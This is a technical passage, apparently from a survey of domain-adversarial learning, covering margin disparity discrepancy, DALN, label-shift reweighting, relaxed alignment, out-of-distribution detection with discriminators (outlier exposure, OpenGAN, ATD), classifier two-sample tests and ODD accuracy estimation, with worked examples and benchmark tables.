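d_s(S, T) = sup_{s′} [disp_T(s′, s) − disp_S(s′, s)].

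The discrepancy is large if some auxiliary classifier agrees decisively with the label classifier on the source but disagrees on the target. The target error is at most the sum of the source margin loss, this discrepancy and λ_ρ, the lowest total margin loss that a single classifier can reach on the two domains. Like λ* in the older bound, λ_ρ depends on target labels.

Searching for one classifier is easier than searching for two, but it does not always tighten the bound. For the source N(−1, 1), the target N(1, 1) and the correct threshold at zero, the version that counts plain disagreements is 0.68, which equals half of d_HΔH.

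Training uses cross-entropy, because the margin loss is flat in places and gives no gradient there. Let r be the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to the label classifier's predicted class. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the label classifier's loss on the source labels, and record its predicted class for every source and target image.
2. Update the auxiliary classifier to increase γ × (source average of log r) + (target average of log(1 − r)). This makes it agree with the predictions on the source and disagree on the target.
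3. Update the feature extractor to lower the label loss and, through gradient reversal, the quantity that the auxiliary classifier increases.
4. Update the label classifier using the label loss alone.

Suppose the label classifier predicts 4 for a target image and r = 0.8. The auxiliary classifier's update lowers the probability it assigns to 4 for that image. The feature extractor's update moves the image's features toward the region where the auxiliary classifier still predicts 4. That region contains the features of source images for which the label classifier predicts 4.

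The factor γ equals e^ρ. For an auxiliary classifier that can take any value at any point,

r* = γ p_S / (γ p_S + p_T),

which is the output of an ideal domain discriminator trained on γ source examples for every target example. The auxiliary classifier is thus a domain discriminator with a separate output for each predicted class, an idea that Acuna, Zhang and colleagues later extended to other divergences. When the features match, r* is γ/(1 + γ), or 0.8 for γ = 4, and r approached this value on target images late in training. Average accuracy on Office-31 was 87.6% with γ = 1, 88.9% with γ = 4 and 88.6% with γ = 6. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large γ can make gradients explode.

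MDD has two of DANN's weaknesses. The gradient for a target feature is proportional to r, so it vanishes if the auxiliary classifier disagrees with near certainty. In the two-interval example, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so the discrepancy is zero and all the error is in λ_ρ.

### The label classifier as its own discriminator

Tang and Jia (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, combined the label classifier and the discriminator in one network, with an output for each class and an extra one for the target domain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing the Task-specific Classifier as a Discriminator*, removed the extra output. Their method, DALN, relies on the fact that a classifier trained on source labels usually makes more confident predictions on source images than on target images.

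DALN stacks the predictions for a batch into a matrix, one row per image, and scores the matrix by its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. For two images and two classes, the score is 2 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), about 1.41 if both are (1, 0), and 1 if both are (0.5, 0.5). The score is therefore higher when predictions are both confident and varied. The classifier learns to increase the source score minus the target score, and gradient reversal makes the feature extractor reduce this difference. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) applies the approach to recordings, including some in different languages.

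Swapping the predicted labels of all target 1s and 7s only swaps two columns of the prediction matrix. The nuclear norm stays the same, so DALN cannot detect this mistake either. Rewarding varied predictions may also cause errors when most of the target data belongs to one class.

### Reweighting classes under label shift

Exact alignment forces errors when class proportions differ between the domains, for CDAN as well as DANN. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the source examples so that their class proportions match the target's before alignment. The weight for class y is

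w_y = p_T(y) / p_S(y).

The target proportions are unknown, but one can estimate them from the classifier's mistakes on the source. Let C be the matrix whose entry C_{y,y′} is the share of source examples that belong to class y′ and that the classifier calls y. Let μ_y be the share of target examples that it calls y. Under generalised label shift, where the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, so

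μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ if C has an inverse.

Suppose the source is half positive, the target is 90% positive, and the classifier is right on 90% of each class. It then labels 82% of the target positive, so counting its predictions underestimates the positive share. Solving the equation gives the correct weights, 1.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives.

Suppose the shift also changes the images, so that the classifier recognises only 60% of target positives but still 90% of negatives. It then labels 55% of target images positive, and the equation gives an estimated share of positives of 56%, when the true share is 90%. The correction fails because it uses the source error rates, which no longer hold on the target.

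The method finds the non-negative weights that come closest to solving the equation. After each pass through the data, it averages them with the previous weights and uses the result to weight the source examples in the discriminator's loss. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that repeating the estimate can fail to correct wrong weights, because if the source error is zero and the features are aligned under those weights, the estimate returns them unchanged.

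On 100 tasks made by removing examples of some digits from MNIST and USPS, reweighting improved DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and CDAN on 94, by 2.3 points. The true weights would have given gains of 8.1 and 2.8 points. On VisDA with 70% of the source examples removed from half the classes, accuracy was 49.0% without adaptation, 52.9% with DANN, 60.2% with DANN and estimated weights, and 62.1% with DANN and true weights. CDAN without reweighting also reached 60.2%, so using class predictions helped as much here as adding estimated weights to DANN.

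### Relaxed alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, do not estimate class proportions. Instead of requiring equal feature distributions, they only limit how much denser the target may be than the source at any feature z:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β.

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary alignment. If the source is half cats and half dogs and the target is 75% cats, a perfect classifier requires a target-to-source density ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 on the cats, so β must be at least 0.5. The source is allowed to be much denser than the target at any point, so classes that are rare in the target cause no difficulty.

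One version caps the discriminator's output at 1/(2 + β). The ideal output p_S/(p_S + p_T) exceeds this cap exactly where the density ratio p_T/p_S is below 1 + β. There the output stays at the cap, and the feature extractor receives almost no gradient. Another version trains on only the fraction 1/(1 + β) of each source batch that the discriminator rates as most target-like.

Wu and colleagues trained on all ten digits and adapted to either half or all of them. The table gives target accuracy in percent, and the last column shows results for the second version with β = 4.

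| Source and target | Target digits | Source labels only | DANN | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

Relaxed alignment beat DANN by a wide margin in three of the four tests with missing digits, but it lost 6 points when adapting from USPS to MNIST with all digits present. A larger β also weakens the guarantee. Even if the labels match perfectly, the target error can be up to 1 + β times the source error, or five times for β = 4. The smallest safe β depends on the target's class proportions, which a developer usually does not know.

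The density limit does not prevent target cats from being mapped to the same features as source dogs. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every connected cluster of target inputs contains a single class and overlaps the source. A continuous feature extractor cannot split such a cluster, so if the source classes are well separated, the whole cluster is mapped to the same region as the source class it overlaps. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. The assumption fails for domains that do not overlap in pixel space.

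### Dependence on pseudo-labels

All these methods except relaxed alignment depend on the label classifier's predictions for target images. CDAN and MDD use them to determine which source images a target image should resemble, MCD and DALN use their agreement or confidence as a sign of success, and reweighting uses them to estimate class proportions. Adaptation can correct wrong predictions if they are a minority, but it can make the errors permanent if most predictions are wrong.

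Class predictions on target examples are least accurate when the shift is large. When adapting from MNIST to SVHN, for example, CDAN would at first compare most house numbers with source images of the wrong digit. Entropy weights help only if the wrong predictions are also uncertain. *IDAL* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2025) adds to CDAN a loss that uses pseudo-labels to match source and target examples. It starts computing these labels after the first few training iterations, which helps only if the predictions have improved by then.

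### Comparisons with DANN

The table gives average accuracies, in percent, from the MDD paper by Zhang and colleagues. All methods use ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-101, and the CDAN row is for the version with entropy weights.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 76.1 | 46.1 | – |
| DANN | 82.2 | 57.6 | – |
| MCD | 86.5 | – | 69.2 |
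| CDAN | 87.7 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| MDD | 88.9 | 68.1 | 74.6 |

Many later papers copy these numbers instead of repeating the experiments. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues reported Office-Home results for DANN, CDAN and MDD that are identical to those above. The source-only figure is probably too low, since Tachet des Combes and colleagues measured 56.4% on Office-Home without adaptation, about 10 points higher.

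The results also depend on how researchers choose the settings. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), CDAN averages 82.6% on Office-31 when researchers choose them by source error, about the same as DANN's usual 82.2%. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) compared a validation score based on source error with target accuracy at different points in training on medical images. For CDAN, the correlation ranged from −0.09 to 0.50 across five comparisons, so a developer relying on this score could easily choose a poor version of the network.

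More recent comparisons show smaller and less consistent gains over DANN. *CPDA* (2026) tested methods on time-series data with three types of network, and CDAN beat DANN in six of nine settings. CDAN's largest gain was from 85.1% to 96.4%, with a small convolutional network, and its largest loss was 2.7 points. MCD beat DANN in only two of the nine settings.

*On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) ranks more than twenty methods that use ResNet-50, and a lower rank is better. On DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures, the average rank was 12.8 for MDD, 14.0 for DANN and 22.1 for MCD. On digits, the average rank was 15.8 for CDAN with entropy weights, 19.5 for plain CDAN and 22.0 for DANN.

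*Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reran several methods with ResNet-50 on Modern Office-31, which adds synthetic images to the original three domains. DANN improved accuracy the most over no adaptation, by 9.4 points, and beat newer methods such as DSAN and BNM. The reported results are optimistic because they use the highest target accuracy reached during training.

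Average accuracy can also hide very low accuracy on some classes. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution*, reran CDAN and MDD on Office-Home with ResNet-50 and the original code. CDAN averaged 68.0% and MDD 68.9%, slightly above the published results, but on the five worst of the 65 classes in each task they averaged only 20.3% and 20.5%. On the task of adapting from product photographs to clip art, CDAN's accuracy on the five worst classes was 3.5%. Giving more weight to classes that the network rarely predicted raised CDAN's average on the worst five from 20.3% to 26.8% and left its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

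## How discriminators score inputs from neither domain

A domain discriminator is trained on source and target data, but in use it may receive inputs that resemble neither. Its best possible output depends only on the ratio of the source density to the target density, so it measures *relative familiarity*, which is how much more typical an input is of the source than of the target. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a measure of *absolute familiarity*, which is how common an input is in the source, regardless of the target.

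### Confident outputs far from the data

Suppose again that the source is N(−1, 1) and the target is N(1, 1), so that the best log-odds are −2x. At x = −10 the log-odds are 20, and the output differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, even though this point lies nine standard deviations from the source mean, where the source density is about 10⁻¹⁸. The target density there is even lower, about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, so "source" is the better guess between the two domains, which are the only ones in the training data.

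If we add a second coordinate that follows N(0, 1) in both domains, independently of the first, its densities cancel in the ratio, so the best log-odds are still −2x₁. The best discriminator therefore outputs exactly 0.5 both for (0, 50), which is far from both domains, and for (0, 0), which lies midway between them and is fairly common in both. An output of 0.5 can thus mean that an input belongs equally to both domains or that it belongs to neither.

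A trained discriminator may not output 0.5 at (0, 50). If noise in the training data leaves it with a weight of 0.1 on the second coordinate, the log-odds there are 5 and the output is 0.993, while a weight of −0.1 gives 0.007. A weight this small hardly changes the outputs on the training data, where the second coordinate rarely exceeds 3.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100% along almost any straight line away from the data. ReLU units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. Far enough along the line, the network stays within one linear piece, and the differences between its outputs grow in proportion to distance. The argument also applies to a domain discriminator with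 ReLU units. Pixel values are bounded, so an image can only be a limited distance from the data. For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that enforces low confidence away from the data.

### Unfamiliar inputs after alignment

Adversarial training removes even the relative signal. At its ideal solution, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every source and target input. Both losses depend only on those inputs, so they don't constrain how the feature extractor maps inputs from neither domain.

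In the two-dimensional example, suppose the label depends only on x₂. An extractor that outputs x₂ and discards x₁ aligns the domains perfectly and keeps all the information needed to predict the label. It also gives the point (−50, 0) a feature of 0, the most common value in both domains. No detector that uses only this feature can flag the point, even with the exact density of the features.

For digits, an extractor that ignores background colour will also ignore colours that neither domain contains, which is harmless as long as the digit is legible. But neither loss trains the extractor to separate a letter B from the 8s. If the B's features land among those of the 8s, the label classifier will confidently classify it as an 8. It is probably safer to run a detector on the raw images, or on features from a network trained without alignment.

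Alignment can also go wrong when the unlabelled target data already contain unknown classes. Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024), in *Your Data Is Not Perfect*, argue that in this case mapping both domains into a shared feature space makes it hard to tell a change of domain from a new class, and that forcing the domains together might cause "catastrophic misalignment". Their method instead matches target images to a learned prototype of each source class.

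### Outliers in place of the target

A discriminator becomes a detector if its negative examples are *outliers*, inputs chosen to represent everything outside the source. With p_O as the density of the outliers, the best output is

D*(x) = p_S(x) / (p_S(x) + p_O(x)).

This is still a relative score, but suitable outliers make it track absolute familiarity. If the outliers are spread evenly between −100 and 100, their density p_O is 0.005 everywhere in that range, so the output there rises and falls only with the source density. The output is 0.988 at the source mean, 0.5 about three standard deviations away, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at x = −10.

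Even coverage becomes impractical in higher dimensions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, demonstrated the problem with two classes of points in a plane. They trained a label classifier to be unsure about outliers by minimising

L = average over source of [−log g_y(x)] + β × average over outliers of KL(uniform‖g(x)),

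where g_y is the probability given to the correct class, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident in empty regions near the data. With 100 outliers in a square 40 units wide, it was confident only where there were labelled points, even when they tested it over the larger square. Nearby outliers mark the edge of the source more precisely. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions instead of two, so the choice of outliers matters much more.

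### Outlier exposure

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used large collections of real images as outliers. Their loss for label classifiers equals Lee and colleagues' up to a constant, with a weight of 0.5 for images. They fine-tuned a trained classifier on source images and outliers for a few passes through the data, then used one minus its highest class probability as the outlier score. The method, *outlier exposure*, therefore needs no separate discriminator.

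The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, for SVHN and the CIFAR datasets, and from ImageNet-22K for larger images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that overlapped with the test sets and did not tune the method to any test set. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar input, including noise, textures and photographs of scenes.

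| Source | Confidence alone | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

Outlier exposure helped less than average when the new classes resembled the known ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs of different classes, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. When a CIFAR-100 classifier had to flag CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure raised the AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%. When a classifier of 365 kinds of scene had to flag 69 other kinds, the AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new scenes, the detector also flagged more than 87% of the known ones.

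The outliers need not resemble the inputs that the detector later has to catch. Training an SVHN classifier with natural photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. But the outliers do have to be varied. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using source images with added noise did not help the network detect other outliers, and that CIFAR-10 images were almost useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved as the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers rose from 10 to 30, and barely improved beyond 50. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 worked nearly as well as the full collection.

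Estimating the source density directly doesn't remove the need for good outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to model the density of CIFAR-10 images, but it usually gave house numbers from SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the SVHN images was 15.8%, which outlier exposure raised to 75.8%.

### Generated outliers

Without a suitable collection of real outliers, a network can generate them. Lee and colleagues train a generator, a discriminator and a label classifier together, repeating three updates:

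1. Train the discriminator to separate source images from generated ones.
2. Train the generator to make images that the discriminator takes for source images but about which the label classifier is unsure.
3. Train the label classifier to be right about source images and unsure about generated ones.

The second update trains the generator to imitate the source, which keeps its images close to the data, and to produce images the classifier is uncertain about, which keeps them out of the dense regions. This combination is meant to produce images all around the edge of the source distribution.

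The table gives AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-10 as the source. The two middle columns use SVHN as the outliers, either with the uncertainty penalty or as an eleventh class. The text on the eleventh-class experiment gives SVHN as the source, but its figures match those for CIFAR-10. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | No outliers | SVHN, penalty | SVHN, extra class | Generated |
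|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 66.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6 | 31.8 | 5.2 | 72.0 |
| LSUN | 40.7 | 34.8 | 5.6 | 75.1 |

Training on house numbers made the network almost perfect at detecting house numbers and worse at detecting everything else in the table. An AUROC of 5.2% means the network with the extra class scored a Tiny ImageNet picture as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 picture in about 19 of 20 comparisons. The network had learned to tell photographs of objects from house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet pictures are on the photograph side of that boundary, just as x = −10 is on the source side.

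The extra class can perform about as well as the penalty. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that many methods trained on outliers estimate combinations of the same core quantities. In its tests with CIFAR-100 as the source, outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 90.24%, and a classifier with an extra background class reached 90.23% with one scoring method. The large gap in Lee and colleagues' experiment may therefore come more from the narrow choice of outliers than from the loss.

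The results for generated outliers are also biased upward, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each test set to choose their settings. Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with the same settings for every test set. In those runs, generated outliers raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% for CIFAR-100. Further training with real outliers raised it to 97.2% and 77.9%, respectively.

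The generator may also miss parts of the edge of the data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found that, even in two dimensions and after much tuning, the generated points did not surround the data. Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration looked better, but it used a classifier already trained on outliers near the data.

### OpenGAN

The discriminator in an ordinary generative adversarial network separates source images from generated ones, so it might work as an out-of-distribution detector by itself while the generator is imperfect. If the generator becomes perfect, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 on every source image and is no longer useful for detection. Domain-adversarial training has the same end point, with target images in place of generated ones.

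Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, get around this by choosing a discriminator from an earlier point in training. They save the network at intervals and keep the version that best separates source images from a validation set of real outliers. Taking the last version, or the one with the lowest training error, did not work. The full method also trains on real outliers. Its discriminator maximises

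average over source of log D(f) + λ_o × average over outliers of log(1 − D(f)) + λ_G × average over generated of log(1 − D(f)),

while the generator tries to lower the last term. The features f come from a label classifier already trained on the source, and the generator produces feature vectors instead of images.

The experiments used Tiny ImageNet as the source and CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes as outliers. Each outlier dataset in turn supplied the outliers for training or selection, and detection was measured on all four. The table gives the AUROC in percent over the 16 combinations.

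| Discriminator | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, real outliers | 63.4 | 10.0 |
| Features, real outliers | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Features, generated outliers, selected on real ones | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Features, real and generated outliers | 98.4 | 96.7 |

A discriminator trained on a narrow set of outliers can fail badly on other kinds. The one in the first row, trained on CIFAR-10 outliers, detected other CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 10.1% on MNIST. This means that in about nine out of ten comparisons, it scored a handwritten digit as more typical of Tiny ImageNet than an actual Tiny ImageNet image. Using features instead of pixels removed most of this problem, and using generated outliers removed most of the rest.

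Kong and Ramanan also split single datasets into known and unknown classes. With no real outliers in training, the selected discriminator reached an AUROC of 99.9% on MNIST, 98.8% on SVHN, 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the discriminator and measured its AUROC on the same validation sets.

The method did less well on street scenes from Cityscapes, where the task was to flag pixels from unknown objects such as strollers. The discriminator trained with only generated outliers reached 70.9%, slightly below the 72.1% from the label classifier's confidence. Real outliers contributed much more than the generator. A plain discriminator trained on real unknown pixels reached 86.1%, and the full method reached 88.5%.

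### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone can try to pass off an unfamiliar image as familiar by changing its pixels slightly to raise the detector's score. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested existing detectors against such changes in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice, and searched for the most damaging change by repeatedly following the gradient of the detector's score.

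Their own detector, the *adversarially trained discriminator* (ATD), extends OpenGAN. It is adversarial in both of the word's senses, because a generator competes with the discriminator and the training images contain deliberate alterations. Each training step does the following:

1. Alter each source image to lower the discriminator's output as much as possible, and train the discriminator to raise it again.
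2. Alter each real outlier to raise the output as much as possible, and train the discriminator to lower it.
3. Train the discriminator to reject generated features, and the generator to make features that it accepts.

The generated features need no alteration, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. The features of real images come from a frozen label classifier that was trained on altered images with a method called HAT. The discriminator was trained with photographs of food as outliers, selected using SVHN, and tested on eight other datasets.

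The table compares ATD with three other detectors. Two measure how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, one using a large vision transformer and the other using the HAT classifier. "Altered" means both familiar and unfamiliar test images contain the most damaging changes. AUROCs are in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, altered |
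|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, distance | 99.5 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1 | 26.6 | 95.8 | 8.8 |
| HAT classifier, distance | 78.9 | 36.9 | 81.0 | 36.3 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.3 | 87.7 | 55.3 |

The best detector on clean images failed completely on altered ones. ATD was somewhat less accurate on clean images but still partly worked under attack, though its 55.3% on CIFAR-100 is only slightly better than guessing. The robust features were essential, since ATD's AUROC on altered CIFAR-10 images fell to 2.9% with features from an ordinary classifier.

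The result also depends on which component the attack targets. An earlier defence, OSAD, had an AUROC of 81.3% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered familiar images to mislead its label classifier, but only 54.4% when they targeted the detector itself. A developer who tests only the first kind of attack would overestimate the protection.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Tamang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that best practices for detecting shifts in high-dimensional real data were not yet definitively established. In their survey, they compare methods using the highest scores in the original papers, without rerunning the experiments, which can mislead. For example, the simplest detector, which uses only the label classifier's confidence, scored 40.7% for CIFAR-10 against LSUN in Lee and colleagues' paper and 89.1% in Hendrycks and colleagues'. That difference is larger than most of the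 improvements reported in the papers.

This discrepancy and the problems raised by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) and Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) are good reasons not to rely on a published AUROC. A better test of a detector uses the inputs that the system is likely to receive, including new classes that look like the known ones.

### Judging a batch with a two-sample test

Detecting whether a hospital's scans from this month differ as a group from the training scans is easier than detecting whether one particular scan is unfamiliar, because weak evidence from many inputs adds up. Mixing the two tasks can make a detector look better than it is. For example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that OpenGAN's evaluation runs the network in training mode, which lets information leak between the images in a batch and affect their individual scores.

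Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn a domain discriminator into a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution:

1. Label the examples by sample, and combine two samples of equal size.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a discriminator on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
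5. Calculate how likely such a high accuracy would be if the distributions were equal.

If the two distributions are equal, no discriminator can do better than guessing, and its accuracy on n test examples approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. An accuracy of 53% is therefore evidence that the batch has changed, even though a discriminator with that accuracy is nearly useless for judging a single image. It corresponds to a proxy A-distance of only 0.12.

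The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the discriminator's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 53% and α = 0.05, the power is 60% with 1,000 test examples and 98% with 4,000. Using more of the data for training can raise the accuracy but leaves fewer examples for the test.

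In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network told apart conference papers on different machine-learning topics in every trial, with 138 to 394 test examples. When both samples came from the same topic, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

Counting correct guesses discards the discriminator's confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a test that uses the output probabilities, which it describes as an approximation of the likelihood ratio test. Confidence can matter when only a few inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose 1% of a new batch consists of letters and the rest are digits from the source distribution. The best discriminator recognises the letters but can only guess about the digits, so its accuracy is 50.5%. A test based on accuracy needs about 62,000 test examples for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the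 discriminator's output for each letter is close to 0. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting individual outputs to find where two samples differ.

The test can give a significant result even when the label classifier has not become less accurate. It can detect harmless changes in background and changes in class proportions, and with enough data it will detect very small differences.

### Estimating target accuracy with ODD

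Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, use a domain discriminator to help estimate a label classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled target. They build on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg from 2023, which trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the label classifier on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic stands for the worst plausible truth about the target labels. If ĥ is the label classifier and c the critic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

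ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + [ε_T(ĥ, c) − ε_S(ĥ, c)] + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. Suppose that the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the label classifier on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 36.4%.

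The bound assumes that one labelling rule is correct in both domains. It also assumes that the true labels disagree with ĥ no more than the critic does, where disagreement is again measured as target disagreement minus source disagreement. The bound resembles the margin disparity discrepancy, which also uses an auxiliary classifier, but here the label classifier stays fixed because the aim is to evaluate it.

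Where the domains overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the label classifier on similar inputs. According to Mishra and Liu, this makes training unstable and the critic too pessimistic. Their method, *overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy* (ODD), reduces the conflict in four steps:

1. Train a domain discriminator on the source and target inputs, represented by the label classifier's features or its outputs before they become probabilities.
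2. Start the critic as a copy of the label classifier.
3. Train the critic to agree with the label classifier on source inputs, all with equal weight, and to disagree on target inputs, each with weight 1 − D.
4. Calculate the bound with the resulting critic.

A target input with D = 0.01 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with D = 0.9 keeps only 10%. The critic therefore has little reason to disagree about target inputs that look like source inputs. (Mishra and Liu number the domains in the opposite order, so their weight is the discriminator's output itself. They also describe a version that should drop overlapping inputs entirely, but its printed formula keeps those inputs and drops the others.)

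Mishra and Liu define overlap as the region where both densities exceed a threshold, but the weight depends on D, which depends only on the ratio of the densities. A target image that is equally rare in both domains therefore gets D = 0.5 and half the usual weight, even though the source labels provide no information about it.

The tests used image datasets with many kinds of shift and one dataset of online comments. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of cases in which the estimate was a valid lower bound. The last two rows use label classifiers trained with DANN or CDAN. All rows use the label classifier's outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

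| Label classifier | Method | Average difference | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not domain-adversarial | Rosenfeld and Garg | 15.3 | 99% |
| Not domain-adversarial | ODD | 11.9 | 93% |
| Domain-adversarial | Rosenfeld and Garg | 8.8 | 75% |
| Domain-adversarial | ODD | 7.4 | 73% |

ODD's estimates are closer to the true accuracy but exceed it more often. With δ = 0.01, the bound should hold in at least 99% of cases if its assumptions are true. Average thresholded confidence, an alternative based on the classifier's confidence, came within 6.6 points of the true accuracy on average for the classifiers without adversarial training, but its estimate was at or below the true accuracy in only 29% of cases.

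About a quarter of the bounds fail after adversarial training. Mishra and Liu explain that alignment can discard information the classifier needs while increasing the measured overlap, which makes ODD too optimistic when adaptation has gone wrong. The weights from the domain discriminator cannot be the whole explanation, because Rosenfeld and Garg's method has no domain discriminator and fails almost as often. A critic that works on aligned features may be unable to disagree with the label classifier on the target. In Zhao and colleagues' example with two intervals, any critic that agrees with the label classifier on every source feature also agrees with it on every target feature, so the estimated target error is close to zero even though the true error is 100%.

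## Discriminators trained on source data alone

Outlier exposure and OpenGAN need examples from outside the source, either real or generated. A source-only discriminator scores how closely an input resembles the source data without using such examples. A hospital might want this kind of discriminator if it has to delete most of its patients' scans before the first scans from a new machine arrive.

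### Cross-entropy with one class

When every training example comes from the source, half of the cross-entropy loss disappears, leaving

L = −average over source of log D(x).

A discriminator can make this loss tiny by giving every input the same output. With constant log-odds of 10 for "source", the loss is about 0.00005, and the discriminator classifies digits, letters and noise all as source.

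Training also never converges, because the gradient with respect to the log-odds, D − 1, shrinks but never reaches zero. The log-odds therefore keep growing for as long as training runs, and *HRN* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this growth can raise the scores of unfamiliar inputs too. The paper also describes how the network comes to rely on whichever input values are largest. Without a second class, the loss doesn't indicate which values distinguish the source. On MNIST, which has bright strokes on a dark background, a network that added up the pixels would give every digit a high score, but it would also give one to a letter B.

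### HRN's gradient penalty

HRN adds a penalty on how steeply the log-odds a(x) change with the input:

L = average over source of [−log D(x) + λ‖∇ₓa(x)‖ⁿ],

where ‖∇ₓa(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. Hu and colleagues use λ = 0.1 and n = 12. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight of DANN's adversarial term.) With such a large exponent, the penalty works almost like a fixed limit. A gradient of length 0.5 costs 0.00002, a length of 1 costs 0.1, and a length of 1.5 costs 13.

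The penalty does not rule out the constant answer, because constant log-odds have zero gradient. HRN avoids it through the design of its network and the way it normalizes inputs. The network in Hu and colleagues' formulas has ReLU units and no bias terms, so an all-zero input gets log-odds of zero, and doubling an input doubles its log-odds. HRN also scales each input to length 1 and then subtracts the mean of its values. The log-odds a(x) of such a network equal the inner product of x and ∇ₓa(x), so for these inputs they cannot exceed the length of the gradient. The discriminator can then give source images high scores only if its gradient points in their direction, and inputs in other directions tend to score lower.

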